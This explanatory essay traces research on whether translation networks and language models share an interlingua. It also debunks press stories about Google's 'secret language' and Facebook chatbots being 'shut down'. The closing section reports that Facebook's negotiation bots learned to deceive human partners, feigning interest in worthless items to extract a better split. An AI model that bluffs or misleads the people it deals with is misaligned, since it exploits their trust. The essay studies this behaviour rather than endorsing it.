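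In the English-centred data, half of the outputs are in English, a quarter in Spanish and a quarter in French. The entropy of the output language is ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ¼ × 2 = 1.5 bits. If the source is Spanish or French, the output is always English, so no uncertainty remains. If the source is English, 1 bit remains. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.5 bits, so the source and output languages share 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 bit of information.

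With all six directions, each output language has a probability of one third and the entropy is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. Whatever the source is, two equally likely outputs remain, which leaves 1 bit. Source and output now share only 0.58 bits. (They still share something because no language is ever translated into itself.)

The target-language token adds only what the source language does not already determine about the output language. In the English-centred data, that is 1 bit when the source is English and nothing when it is Spanish or French, since those are always translated into English. A network could therefore use the token only for English sentences and reach the same training loss as if it always used it. If the data covered all six directions, a network that ignored the token could do no better for a Spanish sentence than to give a probability of 0.5 to an English opening and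 0.5 to a French one. That would add −ln 0.5, or about 0.69, to the loss at the point where the two translations diverge. Gradient descent would reduce this loss by making the output depend on the token.

Adding more languages does not help if the data remains centred on English. In balanced data, the source and output languages still share exactly 1 bit of information, because the source language determines whether the output is English. If the data covered every direction between n languages equally, they would share log₂(n/(n − 1)) bits, or about 0.014 bits for 103 languages.

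The loss does not push a network towards ignoring the token either, so incidental details of training can decide the outcome. This fits the wide differences that Gu and colleagues saw between networks. They also used a language-identification program to estimate the mutual information between the source language and the language that a network produced. As this figure rose during training, zero-shot quality fell. The mutual information tended to rise more under conditions that made ordinary translation easier to learn. In one example, a network at first translated a Russian sentence into Chinese, then mixed in English words, and finally translated it entirely into English.

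Zero-shot translation could get worse while the trained directions were still improving, so builders who monitored only the trained directions would have had no warning.

### Repairs

Gu and colleagues tested two repairs on United Nations documents in English, Arabic, Chinese and Russian. One was to train the decoder first as a multilingual language model, with zeros in place of the encoder's vectors, so that only the token could determine the output language. The other was to generate artificial sentence pairs for the missing directions. Ordinary zero-shot translation scored 15.0 on average, against 37.6 for pivoting. Training the decoder first raised the zero-shot score to 30.6, and artificial pairs raised it to as much as 37.1.

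Arivazhagan and colleagues changed the training objective itself. To the usual translation loss they added a term that penalised differences between the encodings of English and non-English sentences:

total loss = translation loss + λ × alignment loss

The number λ sets how much the added term counts. In the simpler of the researchers' two versions, the encoder processes both sentences of a training pair, and the researchers reduce each list of vectors to one vector by taking the largest value in each position. The alignment loss is the cosine distance between the two vectors, which is 0 when they point in the same direction. After a few thousand further training steps, the score for German to French rose from 17.00 to 25.85 and the score for French to German from 11.84 to 20.18. Both scores matched pivoting or came within half a point of it, and translation in the trained directions did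 not get worse.

Alignment probably also helps with the choice of language. If German and English sentences have nearly identical encodings, the decoder cannot use the source language as a cue to produce English, so it must rely on the target-language token alone.

This network did not have an interlingua in the strong sense until the researchers specified one in the training objective. Ordinary training had partly achieved this. When the researchers compared context vectors for 100 sentences in the three languages, they found that the vectors moved closer together as training went on, but then stopped converging.

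*Rethinking Zero-shot Neural Machine Translation* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) helps explain why, in the 2016 results, a network with four training directions did better at Portuguese to Spanish than one with two. A network trained only on German to English and English to French scored 6.0 on zero-shot German to French, against 31.7 for pivoting. Adding the two reverse directions raised the score to 27.3. Training on the original two directions plus one extra task, reconstructing English sentences from damaged copies, raised it to 31.1.

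The extra task contains no German or French, but it breaks the rule that English input always leads to French output, so the network has to use the token. This suggests that the token explains at least part of the gain in 2016. The evidence is not conclusive, because reconstructing English also trains the decoder to produce English from encodings of both German and English sentences, which may make those encodings more similar. The choice of language is also not the only problem. In the same researchers' tests on European Parliament texts with all four directions, the extra task improved the average score by five points even though 98 per cent of ordinary zero-shot translations were already in the right language.

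### A network with a built-in interlingua

The two problems are easier to separate in a network that cannot output the wrong language. *A neural interlingua for multilingual machine translation* (Lu, Keung and colleagues, 2018) described one developed at Amazon. Each language had its own encoder and decoder, and a shared layer between them converted every sentence, whatever its length or language, into 50 vectors. The network had no language tokens because each decoder could produce only its own language.

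The researchers had set aside a place in the network for an interlingua, but English-centred training did not produce one. Translation from French to Russian scored less than 1 BLEU. They concluded that the network had learned translation from English and translation into English as two separate tasks. The English decoder received only vectors for non-English sentences, and the other decoders received only vectors for English ones, so nothing in training required an English sentence and its French equivalent to have compatible vectors.

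They solved this by also training the network to copy sentences within each language, so the English decoder had to work with English sentences as well as foreign ones. The table compares the resulting network's scores with those another group had published for a shared network like Google's and for pivoting.

| Direction | Shared network | Built-in interlingua | Pivot through English |
|---|---|---|---|
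| French to Russian | 8.77 | 18.24 | 20.87 |
| Spanish to French | 15.04 | 30.08 | 31.84 |
| Spanish to Chinese | 8.62 | 17.66 | 26.03 |

The built-in layer roughly doubled the zero-shot scores, but they were still lower than the scores from pivoting, which means translating through a third language. The gap was widest for translation from Spanish to Chinese, which are unrelated languages.

Lu and colleagues also tested whether the vectors carried meaning across languages. Using only the shared layer's vectors, they trained a classifier to tell positive from negative English reviews of restaurants and businesses, then applied it to French and German reviews. It was right 91.1 per cent of the time in French and 89.2 per cent in German, almost as often as a classifier that received the reviews in English translation. These results are weaker evidence for a language-independent code than they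 appear, because 88.5 per cent of the French reviews and 86.7 per cent of the German ones were positive, so a program that always answered "positive" would have done nearly as well.

### How much languages overlap

Kudugunta, Bapna and colleagues made the widest comparison in *Investigating Multilingual NMT Representations at Scale* (2019). They studied a Google network trained to translate 102 languages to and from English, and compared its activations on about 3,000 sentences available in every language. For each language and layer, they averaged the activations over each sentence. They then measured the similarity between languages using SVCCA, a method that keeps the directions in which the activations vary most, finds the linear transformations that make two sets of activations correlate as closely as possible, and averages the resulting correlations.

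This is a lenient test. The method can rotate, stretch and shift each set of vectors, so two languages could get a perfect score even if their vectors were in completely different places and the decoder could not use them interchangeably. A low score is therefore more informative than a high one.

When the network translated into English, the encodings of different source languages became more similar from one encoder layer to the next, but even at the top of the encoder they were "far from perfectly aligned". The researchers suggested that the languages occupy "only partially overlapping sub-spaces". The overlap followed language families, and often the branches within them. Serbian and Croatian were each other's closest neighbours, although no label marked them as related. They also had no word pieces in common, because the Serbian text was in Cyrillic and the Croatian in Roman script.

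Encodings of English sentences also depended on the target language. Kudugunta and colleagues found that encodings of the same sentences differed more between targets in the higher layers of the encoder. The encoder has to pass on the target-language token, but it can't have done so merely by adding a fixed vector for each target to a common code, because SVCCA ignores constant shifts and would not have detected the difference.

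This evidence counts heavily against the strong claim, at least for the networks researchers tested, most of which were Transformers rather than the recurrent network of 2016. The weak claim has held up well. Languages share much of their representation without anyone specifying it, and how much they share depends on how closely related they are and which translation directions the training data covers.

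The amount of overlap also affects translation quality. In *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation*, Stap (2025) compared the context vectors a network produced as it translated the same sentences into English from different languages. The average cosine similarity, where 1 means identical directions, was 0.86 for French and Portuguese and 0.78 for Greek and French. Tamil's vectors were not highly similar to those of any language with plenty of training data. Tamil gained only 3.6 BLEU points from being in a multilingual network, while Bosnian, whose vectors did resemble those of such languages, gained 20.1.

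Stap combined these similarities with the languages' separate translation scores into a measure of how much each language should benefit from the others. This measure had a rank correlation of 0.77 with the actual gains, with some exceptions. Galician and Finnish, for example, had almost the same predicted benefit but gained 16.8 and 3.8 points respectively.

According to Stap, it is still unresolved whether a translation network needs a language-independent code at all. Identical context vectors guarantee identical translations, but different vectors can also produce the same translation. Gu and colleagues used artificial sentence pairs to bring the quality of zero-shot translation close to or above that of pivoting, though their training objective had no term requiring the encodings to match.

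## Do shared representations and translation appear without training on translation?

The translation networks above trained on pairs of sentences with the same meaning. Similar encodings were clearly useful because the decoder had to produce the same English sentence whatever the source language. But language models train on ordinary text, and their objective rewards only predicting words. In 2019, researchers reported that one such model could apply a skill learned in one language to another, and that a second could translate a little French.

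### Multilingual BERT

BERT, a Transformer that Google released in 2018, is trained to predict word pieces hidden from a passage and to judge whether two passages were consecutive in the original text. Google also trained a multilingual version on Wikipedia in 104 languages, using a single vocabulary and set of parameters for all the languages. The training data did not label the language of a passage or link articles to their counterparts in other languages.

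Researchers tested the model by fine-tuning it (training it further on labelled examples of a task) in one language and then giving it the same task in another. In *How multilingual is Multilingual BERT?*, Pires, Schlinger and Garrette (2019) fine-tuned it to label parts of speech, such as noun and verb. After fine-tuning on Urdu alone, the model labelled 91 per cent of Hindi words correctly, compared with 97 per cent after fine-tuning on Hindi. The two languages use different scripts, so they share almost no word pieces, but they are a favourable pair because speakers of everyday Hindi and Urdu can largely understand each other. After fine-tuning on English, the model labelled only 49 per cent of Japanese words correctly.

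A version of BERT trained only on English provides a control. On a task of finding names in text, it scored close to zero whenever the test language used a different script. Multilingual BERT scored between 40 and 70 even for pairs of languages with almost no word pieces in common.

*Beto, Bentz, Becas* (Wu and Dredze, 2019) tested multilingual BERT on five tasks covering 39 languages. In one task, XNLI, the model classifies whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither, so guessing would be right a third of the time. After fine-tuning in English, the model scored 82.1 per cent in English and 66.3 on average across 15 languages, with a low of 50.4 in Swahili. Fine-tuning it on machine translations of the English examples, which requires a translation system for every language, raised the average by about five points, to 71.6.

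Both teams called the results surprising. Pires and colleagues were surprised because the model had trained on separate texts in each language, with no objective that related them. They wrote this after they had the results, and researchers already had some grounds for expecting transfer. They had known since 2013 that vectors for single words form similar patterns in different languages, even when each language has its own model. Wu and Dredze also mention that multilingual BERT already had an impressive transfer score on XNLI when it was released, so someone had deliberately tested for the ability.

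### GPT-2 and French

OpenAI trained GPT-2, a language model, to predict the next word piece in 40 gigabytes of web text. Radford, Wu and colleagues, who described the model in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019), suspected that a large enough model would learn tasks that people happen to demonstrate in writing. They tested this without fine-tuning, by giving the model text for which the natural continuation was the answer. To get a summary, they put "TL;DR:" after an article. To get a translation, they listed a few examples in the form "english sentence = french sentence" and then wrote an English sentence followed by an equals sign.

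The translations were poor. From English to French, GPT-2 scored 5 BLEU, slightly worse than replacing each word with its dictionary equivalent. From French to English, it scored 11.5, while the best system trained without translated pairs scored 33.5. One would expect this difference between directions from a model that had learned to write English well and could recognise some French.

Radford and colleagues said that even this surprised them, because they had deliberately removed non-English pages from the training data. Their statement is more credible than most because they applied the filter before they saw any translations. About 10 megabytes of French remained, or one part in 4,000 of the data. Some of the remaining text was very useful for learning to translate, including passages, reprinted in the paper, in which a writer gives a French phrase and its English meaning.

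Results on the other untrained tasks were mixed. GPT-2 scored 55 out of 100 on CoQA, a set of questions about short passages in which answers are scored by how many words they share with the right one. That matched or beat three of four systems trained on more than 127,000 examples. GPT-2's summaries barely beat three sentences picked at random from the article. Larger versions of the model did better across the tasks. The team had looked for all these abilities, so only the French translation counts as unpredicted, because it had taken a step that should have prevented the model from learning French.

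### Do shared words explain it?

Pires and colleagues suggested that multilingual BERT connects languages through the word pieces they share. Numbers and web addresses, for example, are written the same way across languages, and the model gives each piece the same vector in all of them. These shared pieces might pull the vectors of nearby words into the same region, then the vectors of words near those, until whole languages overlapped.

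K, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-Lingual Ability of Multilingual BERT*, tested the idea with an invented language, Fake-English, which they made by shifting the code number of every character in English Wikipedia by a large constant. Fake-English has the grammar and word frequencies of English but shares no characters with any other language, not even digits. They trained versions of BERT on two languages at a time, fine-tuned them on XNLI in English or Fake-English, and tested them in the other language of the pair.

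| Test language | Paired with English | Paired with Fake-English | Paired with Fake-English, both scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 72.3 | 70.9 | 62.5 |
| Russian | 66.4 | 65.7 | 53.6 |
| Hindi | 60.1 | 59.6 | 43.1 |

Removing every shared word piece lowered performance by at most 1.4 points. This is a decisive test of the fixed-point idea, because even a handful of shared pieces might have been enough to start the process, and Fake-English has none.

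The last column shows the scores when K and colleagues also scrambled the word order of both languages during the original training. The scores fell much further, and the researchers concluded that structural similarity between languages matters far more than shared words. That may be right, but scrambling also makes each language harder to learn, and the two effects cannot be separated using these scores. Adding layers while holding the total number of parameters roughly constant also narrowed the gap between Fake-English and Russian, from 21.6 points in a one-layer model to 11.3 in a 24-layer one.

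At almost the same time, Wu, Conneau and colleagues at Facebook reached the same conclusion about vocabulary in *Emerging Cross-lingual Structure in Pretrained Language Models* (2019). They paired English with French, Russian and Chinese. Without any shared vocabulary, the average XNLI score fell by 1.1 points. When they gave each language its own word vectors and its own copy of the first three of the model's eight layers, the average fell by 7.8 points. When they separated the first six layers, the scores for Russian and Chinese fell to 35.8 and 34.4, little better than guessing.

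Shared parameters, then, are the main cause of shared representations. This fits the initial failure of Amazon's translation network, in which each language had its own encoder and decoder. It also means that the builders of multilingual BERT contributed to its shared representation by choosing an architecture in which every language had to use the same weights, although they did not specify the representation itself.

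Sharing weights does not explain why the languages line up by meaning. Wu, Conneau and colleagues trained separate models, each on a single language, and found that a simple linear transformation could align one model's representations with another's quite well, although the models shared no parameters. They hypothesize that different languages produce representations of similar shape, and that a single model saves capacity by overlapping them.

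These vocabulary results are among the better documented surprises of the decade, because several groups had published the view that shared words were a key factor, and two independent experiments contradicted it within months.

### Translations hidden in the training data

GPT-2's French raises another possibility, that language models translate because their training data contains translations. Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023) investigated this in *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, using PaLM, a Google language model with 540 billion parameters. PaLM's builders had not deliberately included any translation examples in its 780 billion tokens of training text. Briakou and colleagues searched that text for incidental bilingualism, their term for training passages that happen to contain two languages.

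A program first labelled the language of every token and flagged 1.4 per cent of passages as containing runs of both English and another language. The researchers then read 100 of the flagged English–French passages. Twenty contained translations, and another twenty contained text that was related in meaning but not a translation. Most of the rest had foreign titles in a reference list, conversations that switched language, or unrelated text from the same web page.

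They then searched the flagged passages for sentence pairs. A separate multilingual network turned each sentence into a vector, and they counted a pair as a translation if its two vectors were close enough. They found more than 30 million pairs, with at least thousands for each of the 44 languages studied. This is probably an undercount, because the method covered only pairs with English and could not find translations shorter than a sentence. The total is still small next to the billions of examples used to train Google's 103-language translation network.

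To test whether the pairs mattered, the researchers trained smaller versions of PaLM with and without them. In models with one billion parameters, removing the pairs lowered scores for translating French, German, Spanish and Italian into English by 7.4 BLEU on average. When the prompt included five example translations, the drop was 5.9. In models with eight billion parameters, the drop was around 2 to 3 points in several of the tests.

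Hidden translations explain part of the ability, and a larger part in small models. The rest is harder to interpret, because larger models may be better at connecting languages without examples, but may also be better at learning from what the filter missed, such as dictionary entries and short phrases with a translation in brackets. Either could explain why larger models lose less of the ability when the hidden translations are filtered out.

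Briakou and colleagues also found that the wording of the prompt could hide much of PaLM's ability to translate. The usual prompt names the languages in English, as in "French:". With this prompt and no examples, PaLM produced the right language only 69 per cent of the time when translating out of English. When the prompt used the language's own name for itself, such as "Français:", the figure rose to 97 per cent, and translation quality rose from 31 to 45 on chrF, a 100-point measure of overlapping character sequences. The researchers found the second kind of prompt by looking at how translations appeared in the training data. As with Google's networks, much of the apparent failure to translate came from producing the wrong language.

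### Shared layers in the middle

Later studies looked inside language models for the parts that languages share. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes simple requests in several languages, such as giving the opposite of "small". They found some circuits, or groups of connected components, that did the same job across languages and others that were specific to one language.

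Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, measured this layer by layer in small models they had trained on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. They used a second network to break the activations down into features, each of which responds to a particular kind of text, and scored each feature by the entropy of the languages it responded to. Scores ranged from 0 for a feature active in only one language to 1 for a feature active equally often in all five.

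In the 12-layer models, the average score was low in the first layers, high in the middle and lower again towards the end. This suggests that the early layers process the words of a particular language, the middle layers represent content that languages share, and the late layers produce words again. The pattern did not appear in four-layer models. That fits the earlier finding that depth matters, though the four-layer models had also trained on much simpler text.

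A shared middle does not require English. Harrasse and colleagues found the same rise and fall whether English made up 90 per cent of the training data, 20 per cent or none, with the last model trained on equal amounts of French, German, Arabic and Chinese. Models might otherwise have been thought to pivot through English, which dominates most training data, and the paper cites earlier studies in which the middle layers leaned towards English words before the output language took over. Harrasse and colleagues call the pattern a fundamental property of the architecture, which is a lot to conclude from one small model.

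### Moving a concept from one language to another

*When Meanings Meet* (Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues, 2026) used another group's causal intervention to test whether a model uses representations shared across languages when it produces words. For example, a researcher might try to make a model write the French word for "mill" when the prompt asks for the French word for "skirt".

The researchers give the model a prompt that lists five Spanish words and their English translations, followed by the Spanish word "molino" (mill) and a gap for its translation. They record the model's activations at the last token of "molino", from a middle layer upwards. They repeat this for other language pairs, such as Polish to Russian, always with the word for mill, and average the recorded activations.

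Next they write a prompt that asks for the French translation of the Estonian word "seelik" (skirt). Without intervention, the model should produce "jupe". The researchers then run the prompt again, but overwrite the activations at the last token of "seelik" with the average from the other prompts. They leave the rest of the prompt unchanged, including its five examples of Estonian words with French translations. If the model now writes "moulin", the intervention has changed the concept but not the output language. The French word cannot have come from the recorded activations, because the prompts they came from contained no French.

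Körner and colleagues did this with 256 pairs of nouns on EuroLLM, a model with 1.7 billion parameters trained mainly on European languages. For French to English, they averaged over 42 other language pairs. They repeated the experiment on 26 checkpoints, copies of the model saved at different points in training. As a baseline, they asked the model to translate the word for mill in the ordinary way.

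For most language pairs, the intervention produced the right word at least as often as ordinary translation did, and this was already true early in training. The researchers saw little sign that the model started with a separate set of concepts for each language and gradually merged them. When the output was English, activations recorded while the model copied English words worked best at first, but the multilingual average was not far behind. When the output was Russian or Chinese, the English activations did no better than the average, and sometimes worse.

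The intervention could beat ordinary translation even though it cannot teach the model new words. Körner and colleagues read the outputs and found that some of the gain was an artefact. The French word "avocat" means both "lawyer" and "avocado", and the test counted only "attorney" as correct. In ordinary translation the model sometimes chose the fruit. In most other languages the word for a lawyer does not also mean a fruit, so averaging over them removed the ambiguity. Averaging also stopped the model from copying words that look English, so it translated the French "tour" as "tower" instead of repeating "tour". In these cases the intervention made it clearer which word the researchers wanted but did not improve the model's ability to translate.

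A more serious limit is that EuroLLM's training data included translated text from the start, so its early shared concepts may owe a good deal to those examples. The researchers therefore repeated the test on OLMo-2, a model trained on an English collection that contains other languages only by accident. Moving concepts into English worked in OLMo-2 too, but less well, and it improved as training went on. English activations also had a clearer advantage over the multilingual average. The researchers suggest that alignment came later because the model's exposure to other languages was accidental.

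### Predicting translation from each language alone

If a model translates by reading a sentence into a shared representation and then writing from it, its score for a pair of languages should depend on how well it reads one and writes the other. It should not matter much which two languages they are. Brinton, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Interlingua Hypothesis*, tested this on two models with eight billion parameters each, Llama-3.1 from Meta and Aya-23 from Cohere. They fitted the formula

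BLEU = β₀ + β₁ × (skill in the source language) + β₂ × (skill in the target language)

and measured skill with tests that involve only one language. The best predictor was a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. It accounted for 74 per cent of the variation in BLEU between language pairs for Llama and 51 per cent for Aya. Adding a term for the combination of the two languages raised the figure for Llama by 0.2 percentage points and left the one for Aya unchanged.

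The second result is weaker than it appears, because the added term was only the product of the two skill scores and could not detect, for example, an advantage for pairs of related languages. In a more convincing calculation, the researchers gave each language one number as a source and one as a target, based on its average BLEU scores. For example, if the overall average is 25, Spanish adds 4 as a source and Finnish subtracts 6 as a target, the prediction for Spanish to Finnish is 23, whatever the two languages have in common. Such predictions accounted for 93 per cent of the variation for Llama and 88 per cent for Aya, which leaves at most 7 and 12 per cent for anything specific to a pair.

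The target language affected these figures far more than the source language did. Part of that effect may come from BLEU, which tends to give lower scores to equally good translations into languages with long, complex words.

Brinton and colleagues also intervened on the models' attention heads, the separate attention calculations that run side by side in each layer. They looked for the heads that did most to favour a correct translation over a wrong one, and found largely the same ones in all 56 translation directions they tested. Disabling the top ten for a target language lowered BLEU about twice as much as disabling ten random heads from the same layers. It also made the models worse at the general knowledge questions, which involve no translation. The effect on a test of grammar was smaller.

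In their last and most practical experiment, they fine-tuned Llama on 100 million tokens of unpaired texts, 80 per cent of them in Xhosa, a South African language that the model had handled badly. Its score for translating Xhosa into English rose from 16.84 to 24.81. Fine-tuning on translated sentence pairs instead raised it to 24.88. For a smaller model, TinyAya, unpaired texts produced 73 per cent of the gain from translated pairs. A model that already connects languages can therefore get much better at translating from a language it handles badly by training on unpaired text alone. However, translating into English mostly tests how well a model understands Xhosa, and its ability to write Xhosa may be harder to improve this way.

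### How much the languages share

Together, these results support the weak interlingua claim, which is that translations have similar but not identical representations. This evidence is stronger than any available for Google's 2016 network, because the interventions show that models use the shared part of the representations when they produce words.

These results do not establish the strong claim of a single code for meaning. The experiment with "mill" and "skirt" falls short because it relied on averages. If a word's vector is the sum of one part that encodes the concept and another that encodes the language, averaging over many languages preserves the first part and blurs the second. The average could then work in any language even though each individual vector still encoded the language it came from.

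Pires and colleagues found something close to this in multilingual BERT. They took 5,000 pairs of translated sentences, reduced each sentence to one vector, and calculated the average difference between the English and German vectors. They then added this difference to each English vector and looked for the nearest German sentence. In all but the lowest layers, it was the correct translation more than half the time, compared with once in 5,000 for a random choice. The difference between the vectors for an English sentence and its German translation was therefore roughly constant.

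K and colleagues report more direct evidence against a single code for both languages. Their model scored 78.5 on XNLI when both sentences of each question were in Fake-English and 70.9 when both were in Spanish, but only 57.9 when the first was in Fake-English and the second in Spanish. If the model had encoded meaning the same way in both languages, its score on the mixed questions should have fallen between the other two.

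The shared part also varies between languages. *High-Dimensional Interlingual Representations of Large Language Models* (Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2025) compared 31 languages in four recent models. It measured how closely each unit's activations on a set of sentences in one language correlated with its activations on their translations. This method is stricter than the one Kudugunta and colleagues used on Google's network, because theirs could rotate one language's vectors to fit another's. The correlations were strong between languages with plenty of training data and weaker when one of the two had little. They were also stronger within language families and regions than between them. Körner and colleagues saw a similar pattern in EuroLLM, where moving concepts into Russian brought smaller gains than moving them into Chinese or English, and rare words often failed.

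It is still partly unclear whether any of this requires translated text in the training data. Brinton and colleagues cite two later studies which, like the work on PaLM, found that mixed-language text can be important for learning to translate. They allow that models may need translations to form multilingual representations. The Fake-English experiment suggests that they do not. When K and colleagues shifted the characters of English Wikipedia, they also shifted every Spanish phrase quoted in it, so no passage in the training data contained both Fake-English and recognisable Spanish. The model still transferred what it had learned from one to the other with little loss. However, the model was small, and the task did not require it to write Spanish.

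## Did Google's and Facebook's systems invent secret languages?

Google announced its zero-shot results on 22 November 2016, and by the next day headlines called the interlingua a "secret language". In 2017 newspapers reported that Facebook had shut down chatbots for inventing their own language, and in 2023 American television reported that a Google program had learned Bengali by itself. Each story started from a real result, and the original documents are public, so readers can see where the retellings went wrong.

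### From "hints at" to "secret language"

Johnson and colleagues wrote in their abstract only that their analysis "hints at" an interlingua, and in the introduction they called it "early evidence" of one. Schuster and colleagues went a little further in the company's announcement, calling the clusters on their map "a sign of existence of an interlingua in the network".

Few readers would have known the word "interlingua", and journalists translated it as "language". Slashdot's *Google's AI Translation Tool Creates Its Own Secret Language* includes a TechCrunch passage saying that Google's "boffins think" the computer had developed an internal language. Bayle (2016) wrote in *Google's AI translation tool creates own secret language* that the system "appears to have" done so, but the headline left out this qualification. In *Google's AI translation tool seems to have invented its own language*,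 Morris wrote on the World Economic Forum's site that the system had created something "by itself, with no human direction". In fact, people had chosen the languages, the training pairs and a design that made every language share the same parameters.

The strongest claim came from Gil Fewster, who wrote in a popular freeCodeCamp article that Google Translate had invented a language after the software "determined over time" that translation would be most efficient with one. No part of the software compared ways of translating. Gradient descent lowered the loss on sentence pairs, and the similar vectors were a by-product. Direct translation between languages that had not been paired in training was also worse than translating through English.

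Fewster later put a disclaimer above the article. He said that experts had described Google's work to him as "evolutionary, not revolutionary", and that he was "guilty of anthropomorphising". He left the text unchanged so that readers could compare his gut reaction with the experts' comments. He marked the paragraph about the invented language as corrected and admitted in a note that he had exaggerated the idea of an intelligent system.

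A language has words or signs, rules for combining them, and users who communicate with it. The encoder in Google's network computes new vectors for each sentence, and only that network's decoder uses them. A network trained from different starting weights would produce different vectors for the same sentence, and the first network's decoder could not decode them. Google's older networks for single language pairs also passed vectors from an encoder to a decoder, and nobody called those a language. The vectors were not secret either, since the researchers could record them all, although they were difficult to interpret.

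### Why Facebook's bots drifted away from English

The word "language" fits Facebook's system better than Google's, because Facebook's bots did exchange messages. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) wanted to train programs to negotiate with people in English. In their game, two players see the same five to seven books, hats and balls and have to divide them. Each player has private values for the items, which add up to 10. If the players report different deals at the end, both score zero.

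The researchers paid people to play the game online and collected 5,808 dialogues. They first trained a network to imitate these, which produced fluent English and a poor negotiator that gave in too easily. They then used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries things out and training makes whatever led to a high score more likely. After each practice negotiation, the update raised or lowered the probability of every word the bot had produced. For a word at position t in a dialogue of length T, the strength of the push was

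0.95^(T − t) × (r − μ)

where r is the bot's score and μ is its average score so far. If a bot with an average of 6 scores 8, a word five places from the end gets a push of about 1.5. A score below the average gives a negative number, which makes the words less likely.

Nothing in this formula refers to English. If only one of the two bots is learning, using English still helps it score, because the other bot learned from human dialogues and responds badly to anything else. If both are learning, that pressure disappears. If one bot repeats a word and its partner gives up the balls, both by chance, the update makes the repetition more likely, and the partner's updates can favour any response to the repetition that avoids a score of zero. After thousands of dialogues, the pair may share habits that no person would follow. Lewis and colleagues reported that updating both bots "led to divergence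 from human language".

To prevent this, the researchers kept the partner fixed and made one update on the human dialogues after every four reinforcement updates. This largely worked. Perplexity on human messages, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between when it predicts the next word, rose only from 5.47 to 5.86. The researchers point out that even this rise may reflect different bargaining choices rather than worse English.

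The paper contains none of the drifted text, but The Atlantic published a twelve-message sample, which Language Log's *balls have zero to me to me to me to me* reproduces. One bot wrote "i can i i everything else", and the other wrote "balls have zero to me to me to me to me", repeating "to me" several more times. A Facebook spokesperson told the magazine that such exchanges sometimes still ended in a deal.

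Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, suggested that repetition might be a way of counting. Kahn (2026), in *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic*, follows this idea in translating one message as "I'll have three, and you have everything else". The explanation is plausible for some messages, but the paper does not test it. It also fits the sample badly, because the second bot repeated "to me" seven or eight times in every message and a game never had more than seven items. The linguist who wrote the Language Log post thought it reasonable to call the bots' system a language in the loose sense of "machine language", but doubted that it had the word and sentence structure of a human language.

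### What the "shut down" reports got wrong

The idea that the bots had their own language came from Facebook. When the company described the researchers' finding in its post of 14 June 2017, it added that the agents had "developed their own language for negotiating", a phrase that is not in the paper. A month later, according to Slashdot's *Facebook's AI Keeps Inventing Languages That Humans Can't Understand*, Fast Company wrote that the researchers had noticed the new language and then "stopped it". By the end of July, the coverage was more alarmed. Gadgets 360's *Facebook Shuts Down AI System After Bots Create Language Humans Can't Understand* described the bots as "defying codes provided", and the Sun asked whether machines were taking over.

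The claim that Facebook shut the bots down was partly true. Mike Lewis told the fact-checking site Snopes that "we stopped those experiments", because the aim was to build bots that could talk to people. The team then changed the training and carried on. He added that by the newspapers' standard, every AI researcher shuts down an AI whenever they stop a job on a machine. Facebook had also published the paper, the fix and the code about six weeks before the alarm, which rules out an emergency. The bots broke no rule by departing from English, because their reward had never required it.

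The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?* (2017) mocked the panic but wrongly reported that the researchers had found and fixed a "software bug". The program had worked as written, but its builders had not included the use of English in its objective.

Lewis also told Snopes that the drift was not "particularly surprising". He said so after the event, but the paper had already cited two studies from the same year in which agents invented languages, one of them co-written by Batra. The team had neither specified nor sought the drift, but it can hardly have surprised them.

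### When invented codes resemble language

Batra also worked with Kottur, Moura and colleagues on *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* (2017), which studied what such codes are like when bots start with no language. Two bots play a guessing game with 64 objects, one for every combination of four colours, four shapes and four styles. The answering bot sees an object, and the questioning bot has to name two of its attributes, such as colour and shape, without seeing it. They take turns sending single symbols that have no meaning at the start, with two questions and two answers in all. Both get the same reward, which depends only on the final guess.

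The researchers trained the bots on 80 per cent of the objects and tested them on the rest.

| Question symbols | Answer symbols | Answering bot has memory | Correct on training objects | Correct on new objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 | yes | 100% | 25.6% |
| 3 | 12 | yes | 100% | 38.5% |
| 3 | 4 | no | 100% | 74.4% |

With 64 symbols available, the answering bot mostly ignored the questions and used its two answers together as a code name for the whole object. Symbol 14 followed by symbol 31 meant a red, filled triangle, and so did 40 followed by 1. These code names worked well for familiar objects, but the system was nearly useless for new objects because they had no code name.

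The second vocabulary had exactly enough symbols for the bots to use one question symbol for each attribute and one answer symbol for each of the twelve values, but they didn't use it that way. The meaning of the second answer depended on the first, so no symbol stood for "blue" or "square" by itself.

The symbols took on fixed meanings only when Kottur and colleagues cut the answering bot's vocabulary to four symbols and erased its memory between questions. One question symbol then meant "colour", and the answer 1 to that question always meant blue. The code had become compositional, meaning the bots could describe a new object by combining symbols they already used for its properties.

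The test set had only about 13 objects, so the exact percentages don't matter much. But the experiment shows that a high reward is not evidence of a language-like code, since all three codes worked perfectly on the training objects. The bots developed a language-like code only after the researchers had made the alternatives unworkable. Facebook's bots, by contrast, started with English and lost it, but there too the reward alone gave them no incentive to keep it.

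### The bluffing that received less attention

Lewis and colleagues also reported that their bots had "learnt to deceive". In their example, the pool held four books, two hats and a ball, and only the hats were worth anything to the bot. It offered the ball in return for everything else. When the human refused, it asked for the hats and gave up the books as if that were a concession. The bot scored 10 out of 10 and the human scored 6.

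The bot in this example had a planning step as well as reinforcement training. It generated ten possible messages, simulated five continuations of the conversation for each, and sent the message with the highest expected score. A demand for books that are worthless to the bot can score highest if the simulated partner tends to reply with an offer that includes the hats. The bot can choose this message without modelling what its partner believes, although the researchers describe deceit as a skill that requires such modelling.

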